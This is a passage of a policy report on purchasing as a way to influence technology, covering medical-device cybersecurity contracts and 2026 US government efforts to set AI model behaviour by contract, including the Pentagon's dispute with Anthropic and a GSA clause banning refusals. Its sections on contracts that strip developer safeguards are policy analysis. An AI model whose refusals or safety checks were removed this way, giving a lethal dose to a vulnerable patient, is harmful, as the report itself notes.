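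The form grew from 41 questions in 2004 to 216 questions in 23 sections in 2019, according to Fischer (2020), in *What does the new MDS2 form mean for your medical devices?* *Manufacturer Disclosure Statement for Medical Device Security* (2008), an early revision that the electrical manufacturers' association NEMA helped to publish, concentrated on protecting patient data. Another revision followed in 2013. The 2019 version added sections on remote servicing, malware and the software bill of materials (the list of a device's software components).

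The 2013 edition, as quoted by GlobalSpec, said that makers were generally adding security features to new devices "based on provider needs and requirements". If that was true, buyers were already changing products. But the makers' association co-published the statement, so it isn't independent evidence.

Most answers on the form are "yes", "no" or "not applicable", with space for notes. ECRI reports that most makers supply the form on request, and advises hospitals to watch for repeated "N/A" answers and vague or contradictory notes. It expected makers to take a long time to move to the 2019 version, and warned that they might never do so for devices they no longer actively market. Hospitals may therefore have the least security information about their oldest equipment.

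There is little evidence on whether the manufacturers' answers are accurate. The security consultancy Harbor Labs compared forms from two manufacturers. GE's dated from 2017 and was six pages long. Hologic's, from 2020, came with a software bill of materials, but the list was years out of date and no longer matched the device's software. A hospital that used the list to check for a newly discovered flaw could wrongly conclude that its device was safe.

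*A Novel Approach to Medical Device IT Security Landscape Analysis* describes itself as the first systematic analysis of MDS2 documents. It uses manufacturers' answers as data on the devices rather than checking whether they are true. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of many completed MDS2 forms with the devices they describe. Even a truthful form shows only that a security feature exists, as do many of the control-system certificates.

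### Three weeks of testing at Mayo Clinic

Some large buyers checked devices themselves. Mayo Clinic, a hospital system based in Minnesota, evaluates medical devices before buying and installing them, according to a supplier policy quoted by CENSUS (2018), a security company that Mayo recommends as a tester. Makers can choose either Mayo's own security team or an outside firm to do the evaluation.

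Mayo Clinic's *Vulnerability Assessments*, a manual for device makers, describes a method that Mayo developed while assessing several dozen systems. Two specialists normally spend two weeks attacking the device and a third week writing the report. They get administrator logins, access to the device's files and a briefing from its engineers, but usually not the source code. Mayo reasons that testers need this access because they have only two weeks, while a serious attacker could spend unlimited time taking the same device apart.

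The testers assume that the attacker is already on the hospital's network, and they ignore firewalls and other defences outside the device. The test is therefore harder than the one Honeywell's controller passed with a separate firewall in place. They also look for flaws in the product itself, regardless of any one hospital's settings. If a maker fixed such a flaw for Mayo, it would probably ship the fix to other hospitals too.

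Mayo Clinic concluded that many systems in clinical use lacked sufficient protection. It doesn't seem to have published how many flaws makers corrected or whether it rejected any devices. Mayo's slides on its security programme include the line "Practice drives purchase decision, security enables secure execution". This suggests that clinical needs determined which device Mayo bought, and that security staff then worked out how to use it safely. If so, a maker whose scanner was clinically the best may have had little reason to fear a bad security report.

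Few hospitals could afford to copy Mayo's testing. Two people working full time for three weeks would cost $60,000 (240 hours at an assumed $250 an hour). That could be reasonable for a $2 million scanner, but not for a small hospital's three new heart monitors. Harbor Labs found that many hospitals avoid testing devices that are already in use because even basic scans have made some fail.

### The Veterans Affairs review

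The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs one of the country's largest hospital systems, relied more on paperwork. Its 2012 tender for an intensive-care information system, *VISN 18 ICU CIS*, required the supplier to provide an MDS2 form and a risk assessment, eleven years before the law took effect.

The Department of Veterans Affairs' *Pre-Procurement Assessment and Implementation of Medical Devices/Systems* (2019) sets out a fuller review. In competitive tenders, purchasing staff must collect the form from every bidder and make security one of the selection criteria. They may not buy a device whose operating system no longer gets security patches.

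Staff also record whether the device can install patches automatically and run antivirus software, and whether the vendor will supply a complete software inventory if the department can't install its own inventory tools. The department treats unsatisfactory answers as signs of significantly higher risk, but they don't rule a device out.

The review is weaker because staff can complete a purchase while the department's security specialists are still analysing the risk, although nobody may use the device until they finish. If the specialists object, the department can add protection around the device or choose other equipment, but it may already have signed the contract and lost much of its influence over the maker. A clause that withheld payment until the specialists approved the device would avoid this.

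The department does a new analysis only for a major software update, such as from version 2.0 to 3.0. A hospital buying an AI product would need a stricter rule, because a model's output can change substantially even between minor versions.

### A contract written with the makers

In early 2020 Mayo Clinic began work on a model contract for medical technology cybersecurity that smaller hospitals could use too. It led the project with Siemens Healthineers, which makes medical devices, and Premier, which negotiates purchases for many hospitals. The contract came out in March 2022 (Health Sector Coordinating Council, *Health Industry Publishes Model Contract Language for Medical Technology Cybersecurity*, 2022). The council, which later wrote the hospital guide to AI purchasing, described the two years of drafting as "pre-negotiating".

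Device makers had a large part in drafting the model contract. The second version, the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Model Contract-Language for MedTech Cybersecurity* (2025), acknowledges 12 people by name, of whom five worked for device makers, including Medtronic and GE HealthCare, and three for hospitals. Mayo's Michelle Bentley told Digital Health Insights that manufacturers had driven much of the discussion about critical needs. Their involvement should make the contract easier to sign, but it may also explain some of the exceptions in its 48 clauses.

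| Subject | What the maker must do | Exception or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability with an unacceptable risk to patients | Tell the hospital within 30 days, and send details within two more | The maker classifies the risk |
| Vulnerability that attackers are already using | Tell the hospital within three business days | No deadline for a patch |
| Patch that only the maker can install | Install it within 30 days of release | The maker decides when to release it |
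| Operating system | Deliver the device with at least two years of support left, or provide an upgrade path at its own expense | The parties can agree to postpone the replacement |
| Built-in passwords | Warrant that there are none | If that isn't feasible, a two-year plan or a written justification is enough |
| End of support | Give 36 months' notice | The hospital still has to replace or protect the device |
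| Security questionnaires | Warrant that its answers are complete and accurate | The hospital has to find out that an answer is false |

The warranty on questionnaires is one of the most useful clauses because it can make a maker's answers on an MDS2 form contractually binding. If a maker wrote that its pump had no default passwords and the hospital found one, the hospital could claim breach of contract without showing that anyone had attacked the pump.

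The patching clause needs correcting before anyone signs it. It requires the maker to patch products at all "Service Locations", but the definitions limit that term to business units of the supplier and its subcontractors. Read literally, the clause doesn't apply its 30-day deadline to devices in the hospital. The clauses also provide no refund or credit for a late patch.

The council argued that makers would learn from the contract how much security their devices needed "to be competitive in the marketplace" (Health Sector Coordinating Council's *HSCC’s Model Contract Language Template Represents a Win-Win Cybersecurity Solution* (2022)). That depends on hospitals insisting on the terms, and no published figures show how many signed contracts contain them. The only adoption figures are about 1,500 downloads and 98 comments on the first version, and lawyers, consultants and the makers themselves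 may account for many of the downloads.

Some hospitals were already negotiating their own security terms. Foley & Lardner's *What are you doing to protect your medical devices from cyberattacks* cites an April 2022 article in which Siemens Healthineers' head of product security said that many healthcare organisations required some security wording in their contracts. Disputes were typically about how soon makers had to report and patch new vulnerabilities.

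### What the law added

In December 2022 Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It applies to "cyber devices", roughly those with software that can connect to the internet and could be open to attack. To sell a new one, a maker must give the FDA a software bill of materials and a plan for finding and dealing with vulnerabilities after the sale. It must also have processes, including updates and patches, that provide "reasonable assurance" of security. Skadden's *The Nucleus* (2023) notes that failure to comply is a prohibited act, so a maker risks enforcement as well as a refused application.

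The requirements took effect on 29 March 2023. In its notice *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, the FDA said that before 1 October 2023 it generally wouldn't turn applications away solely for missing the required information, and would work with the makers instead.

The law does little about equipment already in hospitals. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* explains that applications the agency received before 29 March 2023 are exempt. The rules do cover applications to change an older device, but a maker that leaves the device unchanged doesn't have to apply.

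The FDA also allows some exceptions. A maker that can't supply information for the software bill of materials should explain why, according to RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals.

Hospitals still have reasons to negotiate. The law requires the maker to give the software bill of materials to the FDA, so a hospital that wants its own copy needs a clause like the council's. The law refers to dealing with some vulnerabilities in a "reasonable" time, while the model contract sets deadlines in days for reporting them. A contract can also cover new purchases of models that the FDA cleared before the law changed.

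### Who asked first?

Buyers had asked for much of this before Congress required it, but so had the FDA, in guidance that makers didn't have to follow.

| Legal requirement | Earlier purchasing document | Earlier FDA guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for dealing with vulnerabilities | Model contract, 2022 | Voluntary guidance, 2016 |
| Updates and patches | Veterans Affairs review, 2019 | Voluntary guidance, 2014 |
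| Software bill of materials | MDS2, 2019; Veterans Affairs request for a software inventory, 2019 | Draft guidance, 2018 |

The dates don't show that the law copied hospitals' contracts. The council's contract takes its distinction between "controlled" and "uncontrolled" risks from the FDA's 2016 guidance, so the regulator influenced the buyers too. Regulators also helped create the first MDS2 form. The same ideas seem to have circulated among makers, hospitals and officials for years, so it is hard to credit any one group.

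After 2022, changes to the model contract clearly followed changes in the law. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Sector Publishes Updated Cybersecurity Model Contract* (2025) lists the "changed regulatory environment" among the reasons for the second version. That version added a clause on software bills of materials, with minimum contents defined by the FDA or other industry guidance. It also added a clause in which the maker confirms that its product complies with the security guidance of the FDA or another regulator. A hospital that signs these terms could sue over some failures that would otherwise be left to the regulator.

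### Did the devices get better?

In a Ponemon Institute survey conducted before the law and reported by SecurityWeek, 43% of makers and 53% of healthcare providers said they didn't test medical devices at all. Only 9% of makers said they tested them at least once a year. Because the survey took place more than a decade after the first MDS2 form, it is fairly strong evidence that asking questions was not enough.

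Purchase records also show how long devices can contain flaws before anyone announces them. In *Cybersecurity vulnerability analysis of medical devices purchased by national health services*, Bracciale, Loreti and Bianchi (2023) searched 92 million public purchase records from 36 countries and linked 14,478 purchases to devices with known vulnerabilities. On average, the vulnerability became public 3.2 years after the purchase. A hospital that checked such a device against a list of known flaws on delivery would not have found the vulnerability, so it needed the maker to keep looking for flaws after the sale and report them.

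The average covers only purchases made before a flaw became public, and some of the records were for spare parts or supplies. Italy and Romania accounted for about three-quarters of the matches. The average is therefore a rough guide to the problem and doesn't measure how long a typical American device is at risk.

The most common weakness, a built-in login, accounted for 9% of cases and reflects badly on makers. Testers with Mayo's access to a device's files would have had a good chance of finding many of these logins before the sale.

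No comparable figures seem to exist for devices that went through the new process. Blue Goat Cyber, which sells security services to device makers, states in *FD&C Act Section 524B* that the FDA has refused applications under the law since October 2023, but doesn't give a number. Even a count would be hard to interpret, because few refusals could mean that makers had improved their products or that they had learned to complete the paperwork.

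The number of disclosed vulnerabilities is also hard to interpret, because it can rise when makers become more careful. Incident reports don't help much either. *Medical Device Cybersecurity* (2023), from the US Congress's watchdog, the GAO, reports the health department's view that hospital incident data don't show that attackers commonly exploit device flaws. If attackers seldom used these flaws before the law, even a large improvement might not show up in the statistics.

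*Cybersecurity requirements for medical devices in the EU and US* examined whether the security measures in FDA and European guidance would have covered ten leading vulnerabilities. It did not test whether manufacturers follow the guidance.

Old devices remain the largest obstacle. MedIndexer cites a 2023 report by the security company Claroty, which found that 14% of medical devices in US hospitals ran an unsupported operating system while connected to clinical networks. MedIndexer also says that devices last 15 to 20 years, but vendors support the software for only three to five. If hospitals replace devices at a steady rate over that lifespan, they will replace only 16% to 21% of them between October 2023 and December 2026, and some of the replacements will be models that the FDA cleared under the old rules.

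Fixing a known problem with devices in hospitals can also be slow. Bracciale and colleagues describe a recall of mechanical ventilators in which 8,957 devices were still unaccounted for after two years. A maker has the same difficulty distributing a patch if it doesn't know where its devices are or whom to contact.

### Preparation or pressure?

Purchasing may have prepared makers for the law. By 2022 they had been describing their products' security on a common form for 18 years, and the latest version had a section for the software bill of materials. Nine months before Congress acted, large makers had agreed with hospitals on contract terms for reporting vulnerabilities, so they would have found it awkward to argue that similar legal duties were impossible. Mayo's tests had also given some makers detailed lists of their products' flaws.

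A less favourable reading is that little changed until the FDA could block sales. Makers could leave a form half empty, offer a two-year plan instead of a secure login, or sell to a less demanding hospital. If a fix costs $2 million and the only hospital asking for it spends $600,000 a year, the maker may give up the customer. That choice is harder when the FDA could keep the product out of every US hospital.

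The evidence fits the second reading better, at least for ordinary makers and hospitals. After years of voluntary disclosure, many makers still did no testing, and the model contract is known only to have been downloaded a modest number of times. But the first reading explains some of the law's content and perhaps why makers could comply within months. Attacks mattered too. In May 2017 the WannaCry malware disrupted hospitals in several countries by exploiting a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier, which showed the need for faster patching more clearly than a questionnaire could.

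It is also too early to say that the law succeeded where purchasing failed, because the published evidence covers what makers must now submit but not how well their devices resist attack. If Mayo Clinic still tests devices the same way, it could help settle this by comparing the flaws in devices the FDA cleared before and after March 2023 and publishing the totals without naming the makers.

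## What happened when the US government tried to set model behaviour by contract?

In 2026 the US government tried to influence AI models through two separate purchasing efforts. The Pentagon demanded that its AI suppliers allow any lawful use of their models, and blacklisted Anthropic when it refused. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing agency, wrote a contract clause on how language models should answer government staff. Both efforts changed contracts, and the Pentagon also changed suppliers, but it is much less clear that either effort changed any models.

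No other buyer has put this much pressure on a frontier developer. The government can order its agencies, and try to order its contractors, to stop dealing with a developer whose terms it dislikes, whereas a hospital can only buy elsewhere.

### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic was the first frontier developer on the government's classified networks. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave it a two-year prototype agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users also used Claude through a system built by Palantir, the integrator.

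In a January 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He also told it to use "models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, takes this to cover the safeguards that developers build into their models as well as their contract terms (*Military AI Policy by Contract*, 2026).

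Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and said its Pentagon contracts had never included either use. On 27 February, after months of failed negotiations, Hegseth announced he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier on national security grounds. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

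Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. It could have earned at most $200 million from the prototype agreement, so the blacklisting was a far bigger threat than losing the contract, but Anthropic still kept its limits.

The Pentagon also depended on Claude. According to a Washington Post report cited by Tillipman, commanders relied on it so heavily that if Anthropic had told them to stop using it, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

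### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the designation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted the deal was "rushed". The published wording allows any lawful use and refers to existing laws and policies on autonomous weapons, surveillance and intelligence work.

After a public backlash, Altman announced amendments on 2 March. The new text, which Tillipman quotes, forbids "intentionally" using the system to spy on Americans in the United States, consistent with applicable laws. OpenAI added that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services.

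The two companies wanted similar limits but differed over who would interpret and enforce them. Anthropic reportedly asked for outright prohibitions that it could enforce itself, while OpenAI's limits depend on laws that the government interprets. If Pentagon lawyers decided that analysing purchased location data on millions of Americans was legal and didn't count as surveillance, Anthropic could have refused under the terms it wanted. OpenAI might have had to argue about the law afterwards. The word "intentionally" could cause another dispute if a system produced information about particular Americans while doing another task.

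OpenAI also has some technical control. It says the Pentagon can use its models only through the cloud, where OpenAI runs classifiers (programs that check how people are using a model) and staff with security clearances are involved. OpenAI calls these protections its "safety stack". They are separate from the model itself, so OpenAI could adjust them for the Pentagon without changing what other customers get.

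The full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell what happens if a classifier blocks a use that the contract allows. Altman told staff he hoped that good models would make the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also assumed that at least one rival, probably xAI, would offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to fight in two courts.

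On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The Pentagon may still stop buying Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). The government said it would appeal (Stanciuc, 2026, *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*).

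On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national security work the department considered authorised. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work, according to Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

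Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider on 13 October, arguing that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had apparently not responded by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably rehear the case.

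Katsas's reasoning applies to ordinary buyers too. The Pentagon had a signed agreement and still worried that the developer could change the model afterwards. A utility has the same problem whenever the developer updates its switching-order assistant, though the utility would worry more about a careless change than a deliberate one.

### A civilian clause that banned refusals

GSA circulated the first draft of its clause for civilian purchases on 6 March, a week after Hegseth's announcement. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government a licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". It also prohibited the system from refusing requests because of the contractor's or developer's "discretionary policies".

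The draft then stated that nobody had to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers that training produces. This exception considerably weakened the ban. A developer can loosen some refusals by changing a model's instructions or filters, but many come from training. Ramsden and Loring (2026), in *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts the Problem to Implementation*, point out that a contractor may be unable to make a model answer when its refusal comes from training.

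The draft's neutrality rules implemented a July 2025 executive order meant to stop agencies from buying models with "ideological biases or social agendas". White House budget officials followed it with guidance in December, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

After strong criticism from industry, GSA published a revised draft on 17 June and asked for comments by 3 August (*General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology*, 2026).

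| Subject | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any contract for AI capabilities | Contracts in which a language model processes government data, with exceptions for common products such as word processors and for incidental use |
| Licence | Any lawful government purpose | Only the purposes and scope of the contract or order |
| Refusals | Not allowed if based on the vendor's discretionary policies | Ban apparently removed |
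| Neutrality | Contractor must make "commercial efforts" to ensure truthful, nonpartisan answers | Contractor must ensure them |
| Trade secrets | No express exemption from the duty to supply documentation | No duty to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets |
| Flow-down | Contractor answers for any company that provides, operates or licenses the AI | Separate clauses for developers, operators, integrators and service providers |
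| Cost of removing a system after a neutrality breach | Contractor pays reasonable costs, without a cap | Contractor pays only if it fails to fix the problem after written notice, up to a cap set in advance |

Law firms disagreed about whether GSA's June revision kept the ban on refusals. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, report that GSA removed it. Ramsden and Loring, writing two days after publication, say it remained. Pullin and colleagues are probably right. The sentence about retraining that Ramsden and Loring quote is in the March draft, and the ban isn't among the licence terms described in Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*.

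The June draft was stricter on neutrality than the March draft. GSA dropped "diversity, equity and inclusion" as its example of an ideological dogma, but it also dropped the words "commercial efforts". The June draft forbade contractors to introduce partisan judgements through the selection of training data, fine-tuning or instructions to the model. Neither the utility template nor the hospital template goes this far.

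### What GSA changed after the comments

GSA issued the final clause at the end of September, and it took effect on 19 October. For now it is a "class deviation", a policy that GSA can apply before formal rulemaking.

The final clause is much milder on neutrality. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding partisan judgements have mostly disappeared. The contractor must instead use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure the LLM" (the language model) to answer factual questions accurately and objectively, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty. The government may still run its own tests for bias, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and suspend the model at any time.

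GSA capped what a contractor can owe for removing a system at 25% of the value of the affected order. On a $2 million order, the cap is $500,000, so if removal cost $800,000, the agency would have to pay the other $300,000.

The clause generally no longer applies to AI that a contractor uses only internally, but it now expressly covers document and productivity tools with AI features. GSA had excluded some of these tools in June.

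Many of the changes followed specific objections:

- **Licence and refusals.** Pullin and colleagues had warned contractors about both provisions in March, when much of the industry was criticising the draft. Both were gone by June. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, had also commented in March and later welcomed the narrower licence.
- **Scope.** Venable complained that the June draft didn't define "processed by" a language model. PSC also asked GSA to clarify the scope. GSA then listed the kinds of product that the clause covers.
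- **Neutrality.** BSA, which represents software companies, asked GSA to require only commercially reasonable efforts. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the critics of the June draft, whose neutrality principles were a major complaint, as described by Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The final version requires "reasonable efforts".
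- **Flow-down.** Nvidia wrote that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". GSA dropped the four roles and limited the flow-down to subcontractors that handle government data.

Vendors didn't get every change they wanted. PSC considered the flow-down unworkable for developers of open-weight models, who publish a model's weights but not its training code and data. GSA exempted fully open models and open-source components from the rules on foreign control, but not open-weight models. Some commenters were relieved by the final clause but still worried about how it would work in practice (Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*).

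Nvidia's principle makes sense for protecting data, but it weakens the clause as a way to influence training. If a cloud provider runs the model and the developer never handles the government's data, the developer may fall outside the flow-down. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* lists AI design and development among the tasks that trigger the flow-down, but defines a subcontractor as a company that processes, transmits or handles government data. The duty to make reasonable efforts in training could then rest with an integrator that can write instructions for the model but can't train it.

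### Did any developer change its model?

None of the law firms or reporters cited here names a developer that retrained a general model to meet the neutrality rules. That is weak evidence that none did, because developers rarely explain why they adjust a model's answers on politics. A company might also want more neutral answers for its other customers, which would make the government's influence hard to isolate.

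The clause also gives developers an easier way to comply. In the March draft, the government's tests applied to the system "as deployed and configured for government users". A contractor could have passed by adding instructions to the government's version without changing the version everyone else uses. The final clause mentions training, but a contractor might reasonably argue that careful configuration was enough effort.

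GSA's tests may do little to help a developer that wants to improve its model. Under the June draft, the government could keep its benchmarks secret unless it used the results against a contractor. Secrecy prevents vendors from tuning a model to the test, but vendors still need to know what counts as an error. They have no clear definition of "unsolicited ideological content", and two officials might mark the same answer differently. BSA asked GSA to use widely available tests instead.

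### Tillipman's case against governing by contract

In March, before GSA revised its clause, Tillipman argued that procurement is the wrong way to settle questions such as how the military may use AI for surveillance, partly because a contract binds only the parties that sign it. OpenAI's promises to the Pentagon don't bind xAI. OpenAI and the Pentagon can also amend those promises without a vote in Congress, and Altman announced amendments on social media.

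Enforcement also tends to come too late. Under ordinary federal contracts, a supplier that objects to how the government uses its product must usually keep working and seek compensation afterwards. The Pentagon's AI deals may be more flexible agreements that give the supplier only the dispute rights it negotiated. Ending the contract withdraws the technology but doesn't undo what has already been done with it.

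Tillipman argues that in practice the limits depend on the technical controls a vendor can maintain once its model is inside a government system or another company's product. A classifier can block a forbidden request immediately, while a court might take years to rule on it. But the Pentagon's memo treats such controls as potential obstacles to lawful use. She concludes that Congress and the courts should decide these questions.

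A contract can require checks before any harm occurs. GSA's March draft required contractors to make reasonable efforts to give the government access to a new model for 30 days before replacing the old one, or 15 days for a minor version. It also allowed the government to run its own tests at any time. An agency that finds a serious fault during that period can keep the new model away from its staff without going to court.

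GSA's process was also more open than the Pentagon's. The agency published drafts, held a listening session and received more than 75 comments over the summer, and its clause applies to every vendor of the products it covers. Tillipman took part in the process, and the final definition of information that reveals how the government works resembles one she proposed.

This reply works better for a buyer trying to control a product than for a vendor trying to restrain its customer. Tillipman's hardest cases involve a customer that interprets the law for itself and may be able to keep using a product after the vendor objects. A utility can do neither, but it can stop using a faulty assistant. Her point about which parties a contract binds still applies to utilities and hospitals, because their contracts usually bind an integrator and not the developer.

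### What utilities and hospitals can take from this

The Pentagon used its purchasing power to ask for fewer safeguards, and a hospital could do the same for good reasons. A poisons specialist may need to know the lethal dose of a drug, and the model might refuse to answer. But if the hospital's contract banned all refusals based on the vendor's policies, the same product might give that dose to a suicidal patient through the hospital's website. A safer contract would list the kinds of question the model must answer and the staff who may ask them.

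A utility could likewise try to negotiate an "any lawful use" clause that overrides Anthropic's rules for equipment that acts without a person's approval, such as the rule that a qualified person must be able to stop it. If the law did not require that precaution, a contractor working on the line would lose some protection because of a clause they never agreed to.

Neither a utility nor a hospital could punish a developer as Hegseth did, and both have far less ordinary bargaining power. The threat of a government-wide ban didn't make Anthropic drop two limits, so a utility with a $2 million contract is unlikely to make an unwilling developer retrain a model. It has a better chance with requests that are easy for the developer to meet.

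The most useful of these is the period for trying out a new model. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private buyers copy this part of GSA's clause, but recognises that they lack GSA's bargaining power. The hospital council's template already includes 30 days' notice and a trial in a test environment. GSA's March wording also requires access to the new model while the old one is still running, so the buyer can compare them.

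Thirty days would be enough for the invented utility to retest its assistant. If 100 of the 3,000 orders differed between versions, an engineer would need about 17 hours to review them at ten minutes each. The integrator would need the developer to keep both versions available, as it may already do for federal agencies. Extending that overlap to other customers should cost little if the agencies use the same servers as everyone else, but if they have a separate environment, the utility would have to ask for the overlap itself.

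## How much bargaining power do these buyers have?

Utilities and hospitals have bargaining power over many of the integrators they buy from, but very little over the developers that train the models. By a rough estimate, US health systems together provide less than 1% of a leading developer's revenue, and so do US electric utilities. A developer is therefore more likely to grant a request because it is easy to meet than because a buyer threatens to leave.

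### How much money is at stake

Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). US healthcare organisations spent $1.4 billion on AI in all of 2025, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Menlo Ventures Reports Surge in Healthcare AI Usage and Spending*. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in that much in under eight days.

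The healthcare figure comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. *Health systems' AI budget, by category*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that health systems spent the most on ambient note-taking ($475 million) and coding and billing tools ($400 million). The five categories it lists add up to about $1.05 billion. Menlo Ventures (2025) excludes AI features built into existing software from its count of business spending. If its healthcare survey did the same, the true total would be higher, because the survey would have missed some of what hospitals pay Epic.

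Integrators probably keep most of this money. If health systems' spending tripled in 2026 and developers received 10% to 20% of it, developers would get about $310 million to $630 million in total.

No comparable total seems to exist for utilities, so the estimate for them is little more than a guess. The low figure in the table is based on the assumptions that 100 large electric utilities spend $2 million each on products built on frontier models, that the other 2,900 spend $50,000 each, and that 10% of this spending reaches the models' developers. The high figure is based on $20 million, $200,000 and 20% instead.

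The hospital system in the table buys directly from the developer for 50,000 staff. It pays $20 a month per person, which Sacra's *Anthropic* lists as Anthropic's starting price for enterprise customers, plus an assumed $18 million a year for usage. The invented utility's integrator is assumed to have 20 similar customers.

| Who pays | Amount per year | Share of the supplier's revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
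| Invented utility, to its integrator | $2 million | 5% | Invented example |
| Invented utility, to the developer through the integrator | $200,000 | 0.0003% | Invented example |
| Large hospital system, to the developer | $30 million | 0.04% | Estimate |
| All US electric utilities, to developers | $35 million to $520 million | 0.05% to 0.8% | Rough guess |
| All US health systems, to developers | $310 million to $630 million | 0.5% to 0.9% | Estimate |
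| One of Anthropic's five largest customers, on average | $1.7 billion in nine months | 5% | Anthropic's filing |

The shares for whole sectors are too high, because they treat all the money as if it went to Anthropic.

Losing the hospital system would hardly affect Anthropic. By April, more than 1,000 customers were each spending over $1 million a year, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. The company also depends less on its biggest customers than it used to. 程's *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (2026) reports that two unnamed customers each provided 12% of its revenue in 2025, but according to Sacra, no customer provided more than 10% in the first nine months of 2026.

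Customers that Anthropic had identified as breaking its rules provided 5% to 7% of its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion over nine months, more than the whole US healthcare industry spent on AI in 2025. Anthropic told investors that stricter enforcement could affect its growth. If it is willing to lose even part of that revenue to enforce its own rules, one hospital's threat to leave won't change its decisions.

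Current spending understates how much developers want these customers. Menlo's *2025: The State of AI in Healthcare* (Yap, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) estimates that healthcare spends about $65 billion a year on software. If a tenth of that went to AI, it would be more than four times what the industry spent on AI in 2025.

### What makes a threat to leave believable

Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. At the end of September, customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future revenue, less than the company had earned in the previous three months. Anthropic had about $895 billion in purchase commitments and leases. It could afford to lose almost any one customer, but not its customers as a group.

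Anthropic has been trying to reduce the risk of customers leaving by offering discounts to those who commit to several years and a minimum spend. A hospital that accepts gives up most of its ability to leave, so it should negotiate terms on testing and updates before it signs.

The cost of changing suppliers limits what a buyer can negotiate after the first contract. Suppose a utility would have to spend $800,000 to replace its switching-order assistant. If it plans five years ahead, that comes to $160,000 a year, so its current integrator can refuse any request worth less than that to the utility without risking replacement. Before signing the first contract, the utility can choose another bidder without this cost.

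Hospitals face a larger version of this problem with health records. A hospital can replace a note-taking product fairly easily, but switching from Epic to another records system can cost a large hospital group hundreds of millions of dollars. Epic therefore has little reason to fear losing an established customer over an AI clause.

Buyers have a choice of frontier models. Menlo's November 2025 survey put Anthropic's share of business spending on language models at 40%, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, so most of the money went to other suppliers. But PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that a lead on benchmarks fades within months while switching costs last. Its evidence comes from programming, where companies have built Claude into their development systems. An assistant built into a control room's electrical switching procedures would probably be at least as hard to remove.

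A utility with suitable computers could instead run an open-weight model and keep one version for as long as it liked, without asking a developer for version pinning. Sacra reports that US companies such as Fireworks offer Kimi K3, a large Chinese open-weight model, on US servers without retaining customers' data. That could satisfy EEI's requirement for US hosting, though many utilities would still refuse to use a Chinese model near the grid. The utility would also need somebody to maintain the model and correct its faults.

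Waiting can be a good option too, especially when the benefits are uncertain. In a survey by the consultancy Bain, 40% of nearly 1,000 companies reported cost savings from AI of less than 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). But hospitals seem increasingly unwilling to wait. Digital Health Insights, citing Menlo's research, reports that health systems now take about six and a half months to buy AI, compared with eight for traditional IT. A vendor that knows a hospital is in a hurry has less reason to improve its offer.

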